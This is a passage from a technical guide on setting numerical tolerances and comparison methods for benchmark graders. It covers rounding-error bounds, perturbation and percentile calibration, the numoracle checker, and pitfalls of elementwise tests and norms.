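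Repeated trials multiply the problem again. Anthropic describes a measure that counts an agent as successful only if every one of k trials succeeds. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three such trials with a probability of 42%. A flawless agent that the grader passes 77% of the time would do hardly better, at 46%. (The true figure would be somewhat higher, because all three trials use the same stored intervals, and most of the false failures fall on the questions with the narrowest ones.)

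To keep the total near 5%, the builder can divide it among the questions. For five questions, each one gets a 99% interval, and the chance of any false failure is then at most 5%, however the answers are related. This is expensive with few runs, as the half-widths show:

| Runs | Half-width at 95% | Half-width at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.56s | 77.96s |
| 3 | 4.97s | 11.46s |
| 5 | 3.04s | 5.04s |
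| 10 | 2.37s | 3.41s |
| 20 | 2.14s | 2.93s |

For the three accuracies above, a 99% interval would run from 0.832 to 0.849. Ten runs with the same s would give a 99% interval narrower than the 95% interval from three runs. CORE-Bench kept only papers whose code ran in less than 45 minutes, so ten runs of any paper's code would take less than seven and a half hours.

### Tolerances from people who know the analysis

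Repeated runs of one program don't show how much results vary between correct programs. For their benchmark of astrophysics papers, Ye and colleagues asked each paper's authors to submit tolerances that allow for differences in sampling and for numerical effects between equally correct implementations. A value is correct if it lies within the tolerance, and the agent gets credit for a task only if every value in the task is correct.

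Researchers are well placed to set tolerances for results from their own papers, because they know which steps involve random sampling and have usually seen the results change as they developed their code. But a tolerance set from experience has no known false-failure rate, which matters more because an agent must get every value right to pass. One task asks for nine numbers, the median and two percentiles for each of three peaks in the masses of merging black holes. If each tolerance independently rejected 5% of correct values, a perfect agent would pass this task 63% of the time.

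The paper's error bar would usually be far too loose a tolerance. The lowest of the three peaks, for example, lies at 9.9 solar masses, with a 90% interval from 9.42 to 10.57. This interval describes how precisely the observations determine the peak's location. The agent starts from the same posterior samples (the plausible parameter values that the original analysis produced), so a correct program should come much closer to 9.9 than the interval allows.

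*SpatialBench* uses questions whose answers are meant to stay much the same whichever sensible algorithm or settings the agent picks. Its builders also inspected agents' work over several runs of each problem. To set a tolerance that allows for variation between reasonable methods, a builder can run several defensible analyses and accept the range of their results.

The range of a few analyses is narrower than it seems. If k analyses are a random selection from all the defensible ones, another analysis falls outside their range with probability

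2 / (k + 1).

If the tolerance runs from the lowest to the highest result of five independent analyses, another analysis chosen the same way has a one in three chance of falling outside it. Reducing that chance to 10% takes 19 analyses, and reducing it to 5% takes 39. An expert who knows which choices matter can cover the range with fewer analyses by deliberately picking extreme settings, such as minimum gene counts of 5 and 20 for the quality filter.

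If the resulting range is very wide, as with the gene correlation of 0.62 that a human expert put at 0.85, the builder should change the question instead. The filtering task's tolerance of 50 cells is only 0.004% of the expected count, so it is probably too narrow to accept answers that use a different threshold.

Hand-set tolerances also tend to grow over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 GPU kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances and estimates that developers loosened them about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in the Liger-Kernel library now has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. Developers probably loosen tolerances more often because a false failure interrupts their work, while nobody notices a false pass. Benchmark maintainers face the same pressure when agent developers report correct answers that the benchmark rejected. Storing a written reason and the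 supporting runs with each tolerance makes it easier to resist requests to widen it.

### Disturbing the inputs

Another way to set a tolerance is to change the inputs slightly and see how far the answer moves. This measures conditioning directly, without any theory. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, used it for a benchmark of calculations in medical physics, such as the dose from a radiotherapy beam. Small programs called generators draw the clinical values for each question and compute the reference answer. The tolerance is purely relative, and Nusrat derived it separately for each type of question and level of difficulty:

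1. Generate 300 questions.
2. Multiply every decimal input by a random factor within ±0.05%, leaving whole numbers and tables alone. Do this 20 times per question and record the largest change in the answer.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these changes over the 300 questions.
4. Add the error from rounding the final answer to the requested precision.
5. Choose the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the sum.

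Rounding to four significant digits can change a number by at most 0.05%, so the procedure simulates calculating with about four digits. That suits this benchmark because the models had to calculate without running code.

Suppose a dose is proportional to a meter reading and inversely proportional to the square of a distance. An error of 0.05% in the reading changes the dose by 0.05%, and the same error in the distance changes it by 0.1%, for a combined change of up to 0.15%. If the question asks for three significant digits, rounding the answer can add as much as 0.5%. The total is 0.65%, most of it from that rounding, and the tolerance is rounded up to 1%.

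Nusrat's procedure gave a tolerance of 1% for most types of question. It gave 0.5% for beam calibrations under the TG-51 protocol, which require four significant digits, and 2% for radioactive decay. For doses near a small radioactive source it gave 1%, but the procedure varies only the inputs, and people who solve the hardest of these questions also compute and round a set of distances along the way. Rounding those distances changed the dose by as much as 1.0% in 10,000 trial questions, so Nusrat widened the tolerance to 2%.

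It also misses differences of method. Some questions about shielding treatment rooms did not state the fraction of time the beam points in a given direction. The reference answer assumed one value, but worked examples in the governing report used another, which made the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. A 1% tolerance fails everyone who follows those examples. Stating the value in the prompt fixes this.

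Nusrat then checked which mistakes the tolerances could detect. The generators include 97 named mistakes that a physicist might make, which gave 180 combinations of mistake and difficulty level. For each combination, Nusrat computed the wrong answer for 500 questions:

| Typical effect of the mistake | Combinations | Share of wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least twice the tolerance | 146 | 71–100% |
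| Between one and two times the tolerance | 8 | Not given separately |
| Smaller than the tolerance | 26 | At most 48% |

In the hardest beam calibrations, the grader never detected the omission of two corrections, one for the polarity of the voltage on the measuring chamber and one for the electrometer that reads it. The protocol requires both, but the correction factors are normally so close to 1 that leaving them out changes the dose by less than 0.5%, and the answer still passes. A model called GPT-6 Luna also passed a calibration in which it made two errors that nearly cancelled each other.

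Even a tolerance of 0.5% can be loose if correct answers hardly vary between questions. For the hardest beam calibrations, the best single number, used as the answer to every question, passed 29% of the time.

For an agent that runs code, changing the inputs by ±0.05% is usually far too much. The builder can follow the same steps with changes about the size of the unit roundoff in the program's number format, then repeat them with changes ten times larger to see whether the answer moves in proportion. If the answer jumps instead, it probably lies near a threshold. Changing the inputs doesn't reproduce rounding errors that arise inside the program, and a bound from error analysis handles those better.

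### Percentiles of earlier errors

A builder with many earlier runs can set the tolerance directly from the observed errors, without assuming they follow a normal distribution. Shi tested a rule by Sarkar that takes the largest absolute error from each correct run and sets the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. If later correct runs were like the earlier ones, about 5% of them would have a largest error above the 95th percentile, and the factor of 1.5 should reduce false failures further.

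With PyTorch references, the rule rejected 32% of later correct runs for kernels from Liger-Kernel, 31% for Unsloth and 41% for vLLM. On rows whose mean square or variance was close to zero, it rejected 90% to 100% of correct runs. Shi also tried coarser versions of the rule and a double-precision reference, and the rejection rates on the ordinary inputs were between 23% and 54%.

Shi set the tolerances using ten sets of normally distributed random numbers in arrays of a single shape, as a developer might before a release. The later runs also included distributions with more extreme values, data in which 1% of the channels were 20 times larger, and arrays of other shapes. Because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, an absolute limit that suits outputs near 1 can reject a correctly rounded output near 20. Longer arrays also add more roundings to each sum.

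To check whether the rule or the choice of inputs caused the false failures, Shi reset the tolerances using the later inputs. The false-failure rates fell to 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.6%. The percentile and the factor of 1.5 were therefore reasonable, and most of the false failures came from the narrow choice of calibration inputs. The new calibration inputs also left out the rows close to zero, where the rule still failed 88% to 100% of the correct runs.

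Shi also tried 400 ways of setting tolerances from the ten original sets of inputs, with safety factors up to 16. Among those that failed at most 1% of correct Liger runs in every group of inputs, the best detected 31 of 53 planted errors. Raising that limit to 10% increased the number detected to 42. Shi's checker, which calculates a separate bound for each input, detected 50 and failed no correct run.

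Many agent tasks have a single fixed data set, so the builder's runs and the agent's use the same input. The inputs differ when the final check uses hidden data or a new seed, or when one tolerance has to cover a whole family of tasks. The calibration runs then need to include the largest arrays, the most extreme values and the subtractions between the most nearly equal numbers that will occur in grading.

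## Deriving a tolerance from rounding-error analysis

Repeated runs show only the variation that occurs in them. For a short calculation, a builder can instead use the number format, the number of operations and the data to work out how far rounding could move the answer. The builder can use the result as the whole tolerance, or add it as the allowance f to a prediction interval from repeated runs.

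### The worst-case bound

Suppose a program adds x₁, …, xₙ one at a time. Under the standard model, every addition multiplies its exact result by a factor 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. For three numbers the computed sum is

ŝ = (x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + x₃(1 + δ₃).

The terms x₁ and x₂ each go through two additions, so they gain two factors each, and x₃ gains one. Summing n numbers takes n − 1 additions, so no term can gain more than n − 1 factors, whatever the order. Computing an inner product x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ also rounds each product, so each term has at most n factors.

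The product of n such factors is at most (1 + u)ⁿ, and if nu is below 1,

(1 + u)ⁿ ≤ 1 / (1 − nu) = 1 + γₙ, where γₙ = nu / (1 − nu).

The product is also at least 1 − nu, which is no further from 1. Rounding therefore changes each term by at most a fraction γₙ. In the worst case all these changes have the same sign and add up, which gives the bound used earlier to explain conditioning:

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

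For an inner product, the terms are |xᵢyᵢ|. The derivation assumes that nothing overflows or underflows.

In double precision, this bound is often enough to set the tolerance. For a sum of a million positive numbers, it allows a relative error of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ covers every order of addition. In single precision, the bound for the same sum is 6.3%, which is too loose for most questions. Higham notes in *Numerical Stability of Algorithms* that nu reaches 1 after 2,048 terms in fp16 and 256 in bf16, and the bound gives no information from that point on.

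The bound is much smaller if the program adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on. Each of a million numbers then goes through only 20 additions, and the bound in single precision falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Libraries split long sums into blocks for speed, and as Higham notes, this also improves accuracy. But if the prompt doesn't specify the method, an agent may write a plain loop, so the tolerance has to cover that case too.

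### The square-root rule

The worst case requires all n rounding errors to be as large as possible and have the same sign. Usually some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The total then behaves like a random walk of n steps, which typically ends about √n steps from the start. For a million terms, √n is 1,000 times smaller than n.

Numerical analysts had long used this as a rule of thumb when Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, proved a version of it. They model the rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero and size at most u. A product of n factors 1 + δ then differs from 1 by at most

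γ̃ₙ(λ) = exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√n·u

with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). The builder chooses λ. The probability is 73% for λ = 2, 97.8% for λ = 3 and 99.93% for λ = 4. The proof takes the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum, and then applies Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean. It needs no assumption that n is large.

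An inner product needs the bound to hold for all n terms at once, which makes the failure probability up to n times as large. For a million terms, λ has to be about 6.2 to guarantee 99%. Higham and Mary, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, removed this penalty for sums computed one number at a time. They also replaced independence with a weaker assumption, that each error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were. With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−λ²/2),

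|ŝ − s| ≤ λ√(n − 1) · u(1 + u)ⁿ⁻² · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, derived a nearly identical bound for inner products. A guarantee of 99% now takes λ = 3.26. For a million positive numbers in single precision, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | Largest relative error |
|---|---|
| Worst case, any order | 6.3% |
| 99% probability, one number at a time | 0.021% |
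| Worst case, balanced tree | 0.00012% |

The error also depends on the signs of the data. Higham and Mary found that the error relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values grows like √n for n random numbers between 0 and 1, but hardly at all for random numbers between −1 and 1. Each rounding error is proportional to the running total, which stays small when positive and negative numbers cancel. But the final sum is smaller too, so the error relative to that sum still typically grows like √n.

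### Where the square-root rule fails

A model that treats rounding errors as random variables can predict their total well, even though rounding is deterministic and gives the same errors for the same input. Ipsen and Zhou acknowledge the objection that rounding errors do not seem to behave like random variables. In Higham and Mary's experiments with random and real matrices, the probabilistic bounds could be much smaller than the worst-case bounds and still grow at the right rate.

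Some departures from the model do no harm. For instance, adding moderately small whole numbers causes no rounding error. Repeated inputs are a problem, because the same operands always produce the same error. Shi gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by 1 + 3·2⁻⁹ and summing the results. In bf16 the multiplier rounds up by 2⁻⁹, and the sum contains this error 4,096 times, so it is too large by exactly 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent gives a bound of 1.42, and a tolerance set at that bound fails every correct run.

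Rounding errors also have the same sign when a running total becomes so large that adding the next term no longer changes it, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. In *Stochastic Rounding*, Connolly (2021) calls this effect stagnation. Adding 10,000 ones in fp16, one at a time, gives a total that stops at 2,048. This is 80% too low, while the square-root bound with λ = 5 allows an error of only 28%.

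Some hardware violates the assumption that rounding errors have mean zero. The matrix units of NVIDIA GPUs may cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, and Shi measured a bias toward zero on both GPUs tested. Such errors grow in proportion to n. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that the errors have mean zero under stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that depend on the distance to each neighbour. Their result does not apply to the ordinary arithmetic that most programs use.

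A builder working in double precision can usually avoid these doubts by using the worst-case bound. In single precision, the square-root rule with λ = 4 is a reasonable starting point for varied data, but not for arrays full of identical values.

### A tolerance that grows with the length of the sum

The agents in *HPCAgent-Bench* make programs faster, often by adding numbers in another order. Its grader applies atol and rtol to each entry of the output in the usual way, but first raises atol to at least

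ε · √ℓ · max|ref|.

Here ℓ is the number of terms in each sum, ε is the machine epsilon of the format in which the sum accumulates, and max|ref| is the largest absolute value in the reference array. Since ε is 2u, this resembles the square-root bound with λ = 2. The 73% guarantee is conservative because the proof allows every rounding error to be as large as u, and most are smaller. The term rtol·|ref| adds further slack.

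The grader gets ℓ from the shapes of the arrays. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix gives an M × N result, so ℓ is K, the dimension missing from the result. When the shapes don't determine ℓ, the grader uses the number of elements in the largest input. A program that carries a value from each step to the next declares the length of that chain.

In single precision, the benchmark sets rtol = 10⁻³ and atol = 10⁻⁵. Suppose each entry is a sum of a million terms and the largest reference value is 1. Then

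ε · √ℓ = 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴,

so atol rises to 12 times its original value. An entry with a reference value of 1 may be off by 0.0011, and one with a reference value of 0.01 may be off by 0.00013, or 1.3%.

For still longer sums, the allowance for rounding catches up with rtol. The benchmark calls a case ungradeable when ε·√ℓ ≥ rtol, because rounding alone could then exceed the tolerance, and a rejected answer might be correct. In single precision this happens at

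ℓ = (10⁻³ / 1.19 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 70 million terms.

The grader tests this condition separately for each hidden input because the sizes vary. An ungradeable verdict avoids a false failure but gives no information about the agent. A builder who gets one can shorten the sum or require double-precision accumulation.

The same rule would be useless for the 16-bit formats. In bf16, with rtol = 0.03, any sum of 15 or more terms would be ungradeable. For bf16 and fp16 the benchmark therefore assumes that programs add in a tree, and replaces ε·√ℓ·max|ref| with

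½ · ε · (⌈log₂ ℓ⌉ + 1) · max|ref|,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. This is one unit roundoff for each level of the tree, plus one more. The ungradeable verdict does not apply to these two formats. With max|ref| = 1, the smallest permitted values of atol are:

| Terms ℓ | Single precision | bf16, if it used √ℓ | bf16, tree rule | fp16, tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.0039 |
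| 10,000 | 0.000012 | 0.78 | 0.059 | 0.0073 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00012 | 7.8 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

The ordinary atol still applies where it is larger. The tree rule's tolerance does not cover the rounding error of a program that adds long lists one number at a time in a 16-bit format. In bf16, a thousand ones added that way come to 256. The benchmark's published experiments avoided this problem by accumulating sums in single precision for both formats.

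Scaling atol by max|ref| can make the check too strict or too loose. If large terms cancel in every entry, max|ref| is small although the rounding errors are large, and correct answers may fail. *HPCAgent-Bench* reports that cancellation made it impossible, on some of the original inputs, to accept valid reorderings and still reject wrong outputs, so it designs the inputs and the tolerance together. One large entry also loosens the check on all the others. If the largest of the million-term sums is 1,000, atol becomes 0.12 for every entry, including one whose correct value is 0.05.

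### Why no fixed atol and rtol suits all inputs

The error bound for a sum depends on the absolute terms, which a grader cannot recover from the reference value alone. Take 10,000 numbers in single precision and the square-root rule with λ = 4:

| Terms | Exact sum | Allowed error | Relative to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All near 1 | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.0024% |
| All near 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 240 | 0.0024% |
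| Half near 1,000, half near −1,000 | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |

An rtol of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ suits the first two lists but allows an error of only 0.05 on the third. Raising atol to 240 covers the third list, but the grader then accepts 9,800 as the sum of the first, an error about 800 times as large as rounding could plausibly produce. Raising rtol to 12% instead also covers the third list, but it allows an even larger error on the first.

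If the builder has the input, it is easy to calculate the tolerance from the data. For a NumPy array `x` of single-precision numbers, the allowed error is

`4 * x.size**0.5 * 2**-24 * abs(x).sum(dtype="float64")`.

Shi states the general condition. Let ρ(x) be the largest error that any correct implementation can make on input x, and v(x) the exact result. A fixed tolerance avoids false failures only if

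atol + rtol·|v(x)| ≥ ρ(x)

for every input the grader will ever use. It is then too loose on the easy inputs by roughly the ratio between the hardest and easiest cases. For the RMSNorm gradient described earlier, this ratio was 20. Shi obtained this figure from simulated correct programs with different orders of addition, using 20 seeds and four array shapes for each kind of input. With a double-precision reference instead of PyTorch's, a different kind of input needed the largest tolerance, so a builder cannot reliably tell in advance which inputs are hardest.

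Even a carefully chosen fixed tolerance can fail when the inputs change. Shi selected a tolerance for each library that failed at most 1% of correct runs in every group of earlier inputs, and then applied it to new kinds of data:

| New inputs | Correct runs that failed |
|---|---|
| More extreme values than usual | 2.6% |
| Sizes spread from 0.001 to 1,000 | 29.1% |
| Values near 1,000 that differ by about 1 | 30.1% |
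| Extremely small values | 0.1% |

The last result is no success. When every value is far below atol, the grader accepts almost anything, including an array of zeros.

Tolerances that account for the number format and the length of the sum can still fail correct runs. A proposal for AMD's aiter library calculates both tolerances from the formats, the number of terms and the size of the largest reference value. In Shi's tests, this formula failed 3.3% of correct runs for Liger-Kernel, 8.7% for Unsloth and 97% for vLLM. Some of these failures probably came from inaccurate PyTorch references, but the formula also leaves out cancellation and errors from earlier steps.

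### Calculating a bound for each output

Shi's own checker, numoracle, calculates a separate error bound for each output entry. The builder first writes a short reference program, much like ordinary PyTorch code, and specifies the precision plan in it: the rounding format for each operation, the accumulation format for each sum, and the accuracy of each elementary function. For RMSNorm, the program squares the inputs and sums them in single precision, divides by the row length, takes the reciprocal square root, and stores the normalised row in bf16 before applying the weights.

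Any implementation that performs the prescribed roundings counts as correct, whatever its order of additions. The goal of numoracle is to enclose all the answers such implementations can give, without listing each answer.

To do so, it runs the reference program in double precision and attaches an error estimate to every intermediate value. The double-precision result is called the shadow value. The error estimate has a fixed part, for errors of which only the maximum size is known, and a random part, for ordinary roundings. Each operation updates both:

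- A rounding adds an error of up to u times the largest value the intermediate result could have.
- An addition combines random errors from separate roundings like the sides of a right triangle, so errors of 3 and 4 units give 5. If the errors could come from the same rounding, it adds them directly and gets 7.
- A function such as the square root multiplies the error by the size of its derivative at the shadow value, then adds an allowance for curvature and for the library's own error.

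Adding shared errors directly handles the 4,096 repeated ones. For that example, numoracle gives a bound of 17.1, which covers the actual error of 8. Multiplying by the derivative widens the bound on difficult inputs, such as rows close to zero, and keeps it narrow on ordinary ones.

At the end, the bound for each output is

B = D + min(W, λR), where λ = √(2·ln(8N/δ)).

D is the fixed part of the error, W is the worst-case total of the random part, and R is the random part's combined size when errors partly cancel. N is the number of output entries, and δ is the permitted probability of a false failure anywhere in the output, normally one in a million. λ is about 5.6 for one entry and about 7.7 for a million, so checking many entries reduces sensitivity only slightly.

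As an example, consider the mean of 4,096 positive single-precision numbers, stored at the end in bf16. Suppose the shadow value is 1.904. Before the final rounding, the bound is approximately

5.64 × √4,096 × 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ × 1.904 ≈ 0.00004,

so a correct program has a value between 1.90396 and 1.90404 at that point. The neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1.8984375 and 1.90625, and everything in this range rounds to 1.90625. That is the only answer numoracle accepts. A faulty program that cuts off the extra digits would return 1.8984375, which is off by 0.0056. A tolerance of one unit roundoff, or 0.0074 here, would accept it. numoracle therefore makes two checks, one that the output lies within B of the shadow value, and one that it lies in the range of correctly rounded results.

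The calculation sometimes produces no usable bound because a divisor's error range includes zero, a logarithm's argument may reach a value where the logarithm is undefined, or an error range extends past the largest number the format can hold. In these cases, numoracle returns "inconclusive" instead of failing the program. On the new kinds of input, this happened in 3.7% of the calls on each GPU. All of these calls had correct programs, so a grader that treated "inconclusive" as a failure would have produced false failures.

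### What numoracle assumes and costs

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. Each ordinary rounding error has mean zero, whatever the earlier errors were. This is plausible for varied data and fails for arrays of identical values.
2. Elementary functions and matrix units are as accurate as their profiles state. Before testing on a new GPU or compiler version, numoracle runs each function on about four million inputs, which takes less than a minute. For matrix units that cut off digits, it uses a worst-case bound.
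3. No value overflows, and every divisor, root and logarithm stays within its valid range. If numoracle can't confirm this, the verdict is inconclusive.
4. Double precision is accurate enough to compute the shadow value and the bound.

The one-in-a-million probability comes from the model in the first assumption. It isn't a frequency over repeated runs, since a deterministic program makes the same errors each time. A separate mode drops the assumption of mean zero and uses worst-case bounds throughout. These bounds are 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide as the default ones for matrix products in very low precision, and 4.4 times as wide for cross-entropy, a common loss function. On the ordinary inputs, this mode still detected almost as many faulty runs as the default mode.

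The builder also has to get the specification right. A plan that requires more precision than the real program uses causes false failures, and one that permits too much rounding lets errors through. Writing a reference requires knowing where the program rounds, though the references themselves are short. Those for the Liger kernels are 10 to 29 lines, and the longest, for a kernel in the Mamba2 language-model architecture, is 145 lines with its helper functions.

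Checking the outputs took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel on one GPU and 80 times as long on the other. This adds little time when the kernel takes about a tenth of a millisecond. On the faster GPU, building the reference and checking the outputs took about 21 milliseconds in total. For a computation that runs for an hour, checks that took 80 times as long would run for more than three days.

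### Where error analysis is practical

Error analysis works well for short numerical programs whose operations the builder knows, such as a sum, a mean, a matrix product or a single GPU kernel. Higham and Mary also give square-root bounds for solving systems of linear equations and for standard matrix factorisations, so a builder need not derive those. The builder does need the input, because the useful bounds depend on it.

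A research pipeline rarely meets these conditions. It may call dozens of libraries that don't document where they round or how they group their sums. It may also contain a stopping rule, a filter or a clustering step, where a small error changes which operations the program runs next. numoracle requires a fixed sequence of operations and assumes that any selection of entries depends only on the inputs, so it can't handle a filter that depends on a computed value.

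Error bounds also become too pessimistic in long calculations. One step of the logistic map multiplies an error by at most 4, so a simple worst-case bound in double precision reaches 1 after 27 steps. The typical error only doubles at each step, so it takes about twice as long to reach 1. A grader that used the worst-case bound as its tolerance would accept any answer well before the results of correct programs had diverged.

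Analysing only the last step of a pipeline can greatly understate how much the result varies. A language model's accuracy on 1,000 questions is a sum of zeros and ones divided by 1,000. In double precision only the division rounds, so the error bound is about 10⁻¹⁶, but Yuan and colleagues saw accuracies vary by several percentage points because the model's answers had changed. To set a tolerance for such a result, the builder has to run the whole pipeline under different conditions and measure the spread. The builder can still use error analysis to set the tolerance for a separate question about a well-defined intermediate step, such as the mean of a supplied column of measurements.

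## Choosing how to compare the answer with the reference

A grader can measure the difference that a tolerance limits in several ways. It can compare an array with the reference entry by entry, compare the array as a whole, or substitute the answer into the equation it should solve. A limit of 0.1% may be strict under one of these methods and let an array of zeros pass under another.

### Exact matching and overlap

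Exact matching suits answers that rounding can't change, such as labels, multiple-choice options and most counts. *HPCAgent-Bench* requires integer and true-or-false outputs to match exactly. Exact matching usually fails when the same answer is formatted differently. The strings "864268", "864,268" and "864268.0" all give the same count, but a grader that compares text accepts only the one written like the reference. The grader should convert both the answer and the reference to numbers before comparing them.

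Some floating-point answers should also match the reference almost exactly. Two tasks from Sun and colleagues only move stored values to neighbouring grid cells, so a correct program does no rounding. The tolerance for both tasks is a relative error of 10⁻⁹, far below the unit roundoff of single precision.

For lists, an exact match is usually too strict. *SpatialBench* grades many questions about marker genes (genes that identify a cell type) by precision at K, the share of the agent's first K genes that are in the reference list. If K is 5 and four of the first five genes are in the list, the score is 0.8. The order within the first five does not matter, but if the fifth and sixth genes are nearly tied, a small numerical difference between runs can swap them and change the score.

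### The elementwise test

In the test |x − ref| ≤ atol + rtol·|ref|, the relative part of the tolerance depends only on the reference value, so swapping the two numbers can change the result. NumPy's `isclose(a, b)` takes the second argument as the reference value. Swapping the arguments makes little difference when rtol is small. With a reference value of 10, it raises the highest accepted answer from 10.1 to about 10.101 at an rtol of 1%, but from 15 to 20 at an rtol of 50%.

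In a hand-written test, the swap can also let infinity pass. If x is infinite and the code multiplies rtol by |x|, both sides of the inequality are infinite, and infinity ≤ infinity is true. NaN causes a similar problem, because every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false:

- `if abs(x - ref) > tol: fail()` accepts NaN.
- `if not abs(x - ref) <= tol: fail()` rejects it.

Sun and colleagues fail any output that contains NaN or infinity before they apply a tolerance, and two of the submissions they evaluated failed this way. This is the safest rule when every correct value is finite. If NaN is a legitimate value, such as a marker for missing measurements, the grader can follow *HPCAgent-Bench* and require NaN and infinities in the same positions as in the reference. The builder then has to inspect the reference array, because a failed reference run that produced only NaN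 would match an answer that failed the same way.

When the reference is near zero, the relative part of the tolerance becomes negligible and atol determines the result. With NumPy's default atol of 10⁻⁸, `isclose(1e-9, 2e-9)` is true although one number is twice the other. Setting atol to zero causes the opposite problem. In Python, `math.sin(math.pi)` returns about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of zero because `math.pi` is not exactly π, and a purely relative test against zero rejects that result.

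An atol is also in the answer's units, so it can be too loose if those units make the answer a very small number. If a wavelength of 500 nanometres is stored in metres, as 5 × 10⁻⁷, the NumPy defaults accept anything from about 490 to 510 nanometres. If the builder stores it in nanometres, as 500, the defaults accept only 499.995 to 500.005. For positive quantities that span many orders of magnitude, such as p-values, comparing logarithms avoids this problem. P-values of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ count as equal under the default atol, but their base-10 logarithms differ by 3.

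The defaults vary a great deal between functions. NumPy gives `isclose` an rtol of 10⁻⁵, while NumPy's `assert_allclose`, written for software tests, has a tighter rtol and no absolute part. PyTorch's `assert_close` chooses both tolerances by number format. The last column gives the largest error that each accepts when the reference value is 0.001:

| Function and format | rtol | atol | Accepted error at 0.001 |
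|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy `isclose` | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.002% |
| NumPy `assert_allclose` | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0.00001% |
| PyTorch `assert_close`, double | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% |
| PyTorch `assert_close`, single | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0% |
| PyTorch `assert_close`, fp16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1% |
| PyTorch `assert_close`, bf16 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2.6% |

The strictest and loosest single- or double-precision checks in this table differ by a factor of 100,000. The two NumPy functions also handle NaN differently. By default, `isclose` treats two NaNs as different, while `assert_allclose` treats NaNs in matching positions as equal. Replacing one function with the other therefore changes the grader. Writing out rtol, atol and the treatment of NaN in every call is better than relying on the defaults.

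### Norms over a whole array

A norm condenses all the differences in an array into one number. The relative L2 error,

‖x − ref‖₂ / ‖ref‖₂,

divides the root of the summed squared differences by the same quantity for the reference. Sun and colleagues use it for most of their comparisons and compute it in double precision, although the agents' programs work in single precision.

Elementwise tests and norms miss different mistakes. *HPCAgent-Bench* applies both, and requires a relative L2 error no larger than rtol, because errors that are small enough to pass one at a time can add up across the output. Take its single-precision tolerances, rtol = 10⁻³ and atol = 10⁻⁵, and two arrays of a million entries:

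- If every reference value is 0.00001, an array of zeros passes the elementwise test, since each difference is within atol. Its relative L2 error is 1, which is a thousand times the limit.
- If every reference value is 1, the norm of the reference is 1,000, so the L2 check allows a total difference of 1. One entry could be 1.99 instead of 1 and pass. The elementwise test rejects it.

The L2 check adds nothing when atol is zero, because if every difference is at most rtol·|ref|, squaring and adding shows that the whole array is also within rtol in the L2 norm. The check therefore limits the slack that atol introduces, which can be large for long sums. Adding this check reduced false passes in the benchmark's study of corrupted outputs.

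A norm can tolerate an isolated difference, which is sometimes useful. In `ccd_ee`, one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the program computes when the edges of moving sheets of cloth collide. In one submission, every time of impact except one matched the reference to within one unit in the last place. The edge with the mismatched time crossed another edge about 10⁻⁶ from its end. Cancellation made the program miss that crossing and return the edge's next collision. Sun and colleagues judged the submission correct, and its relative L2 error was 0.57 of the tolerance. An elementwise test with a similar tolerance would have failed it.

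The builder did not deliberately choose the limit of this leniency. Four unrelated errors of that size would double the L2 error to 1.14 times the tolerance, so the answer would fail. If correct programs may disagree on a few borderline entries, the grader can instead allow a fixed number of entries to differ and apply a strict tolerance to the rest.

A relative norm works poorly when one array contains both large and small quantities. If an array holds pressures near 100,000 and velocities near 1, a completely wrong velocity field barely changes the norm. Sun and colleagues mostly avoid this by checking quantities separately, often with one norm for each velocity component.

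For quantities that pass through zero, the error can be divided by a scale taken from the problem instead of by the reference value. For example, one task computes the distance from each grid point to a surface, which is zero on the surface itself. The check divides the largest absolute error by the width of a grid cell and requires the result to be below 10⁻⁴.

*SpatialBench* uses another whole-array measure, cosine similarity, for three questions about distributions:

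(x · ref) / (‖x‖₂ ‖ref‖₂).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two arrays are proportional, so it ignores overall scale. It can also be close to 1 when the arrays differ substantially in a large group. If three cell types make up 70%, 20% and 10% of a tissue and the agent reports 60%, 30% and 10%, the cosine similarity is 0.98, although two of the shares are off by ten percentage points. An absolute tolerance on each share, in percentage points, is easier to interpret.

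### Displacement instead of position

A relative error is small whenever the reference value is large, even if the part that the agent had to compute is completely wrong. Suppose a particle starts 1,000 metres from the origin and should move 0.01 metres in one step of a simulation:

| Program | Final position | Relative error of position | Relative error of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1000.01 | 0 | 0 |
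| Leaves the particle in place | 1000.00 | 0.00001 | 1 |
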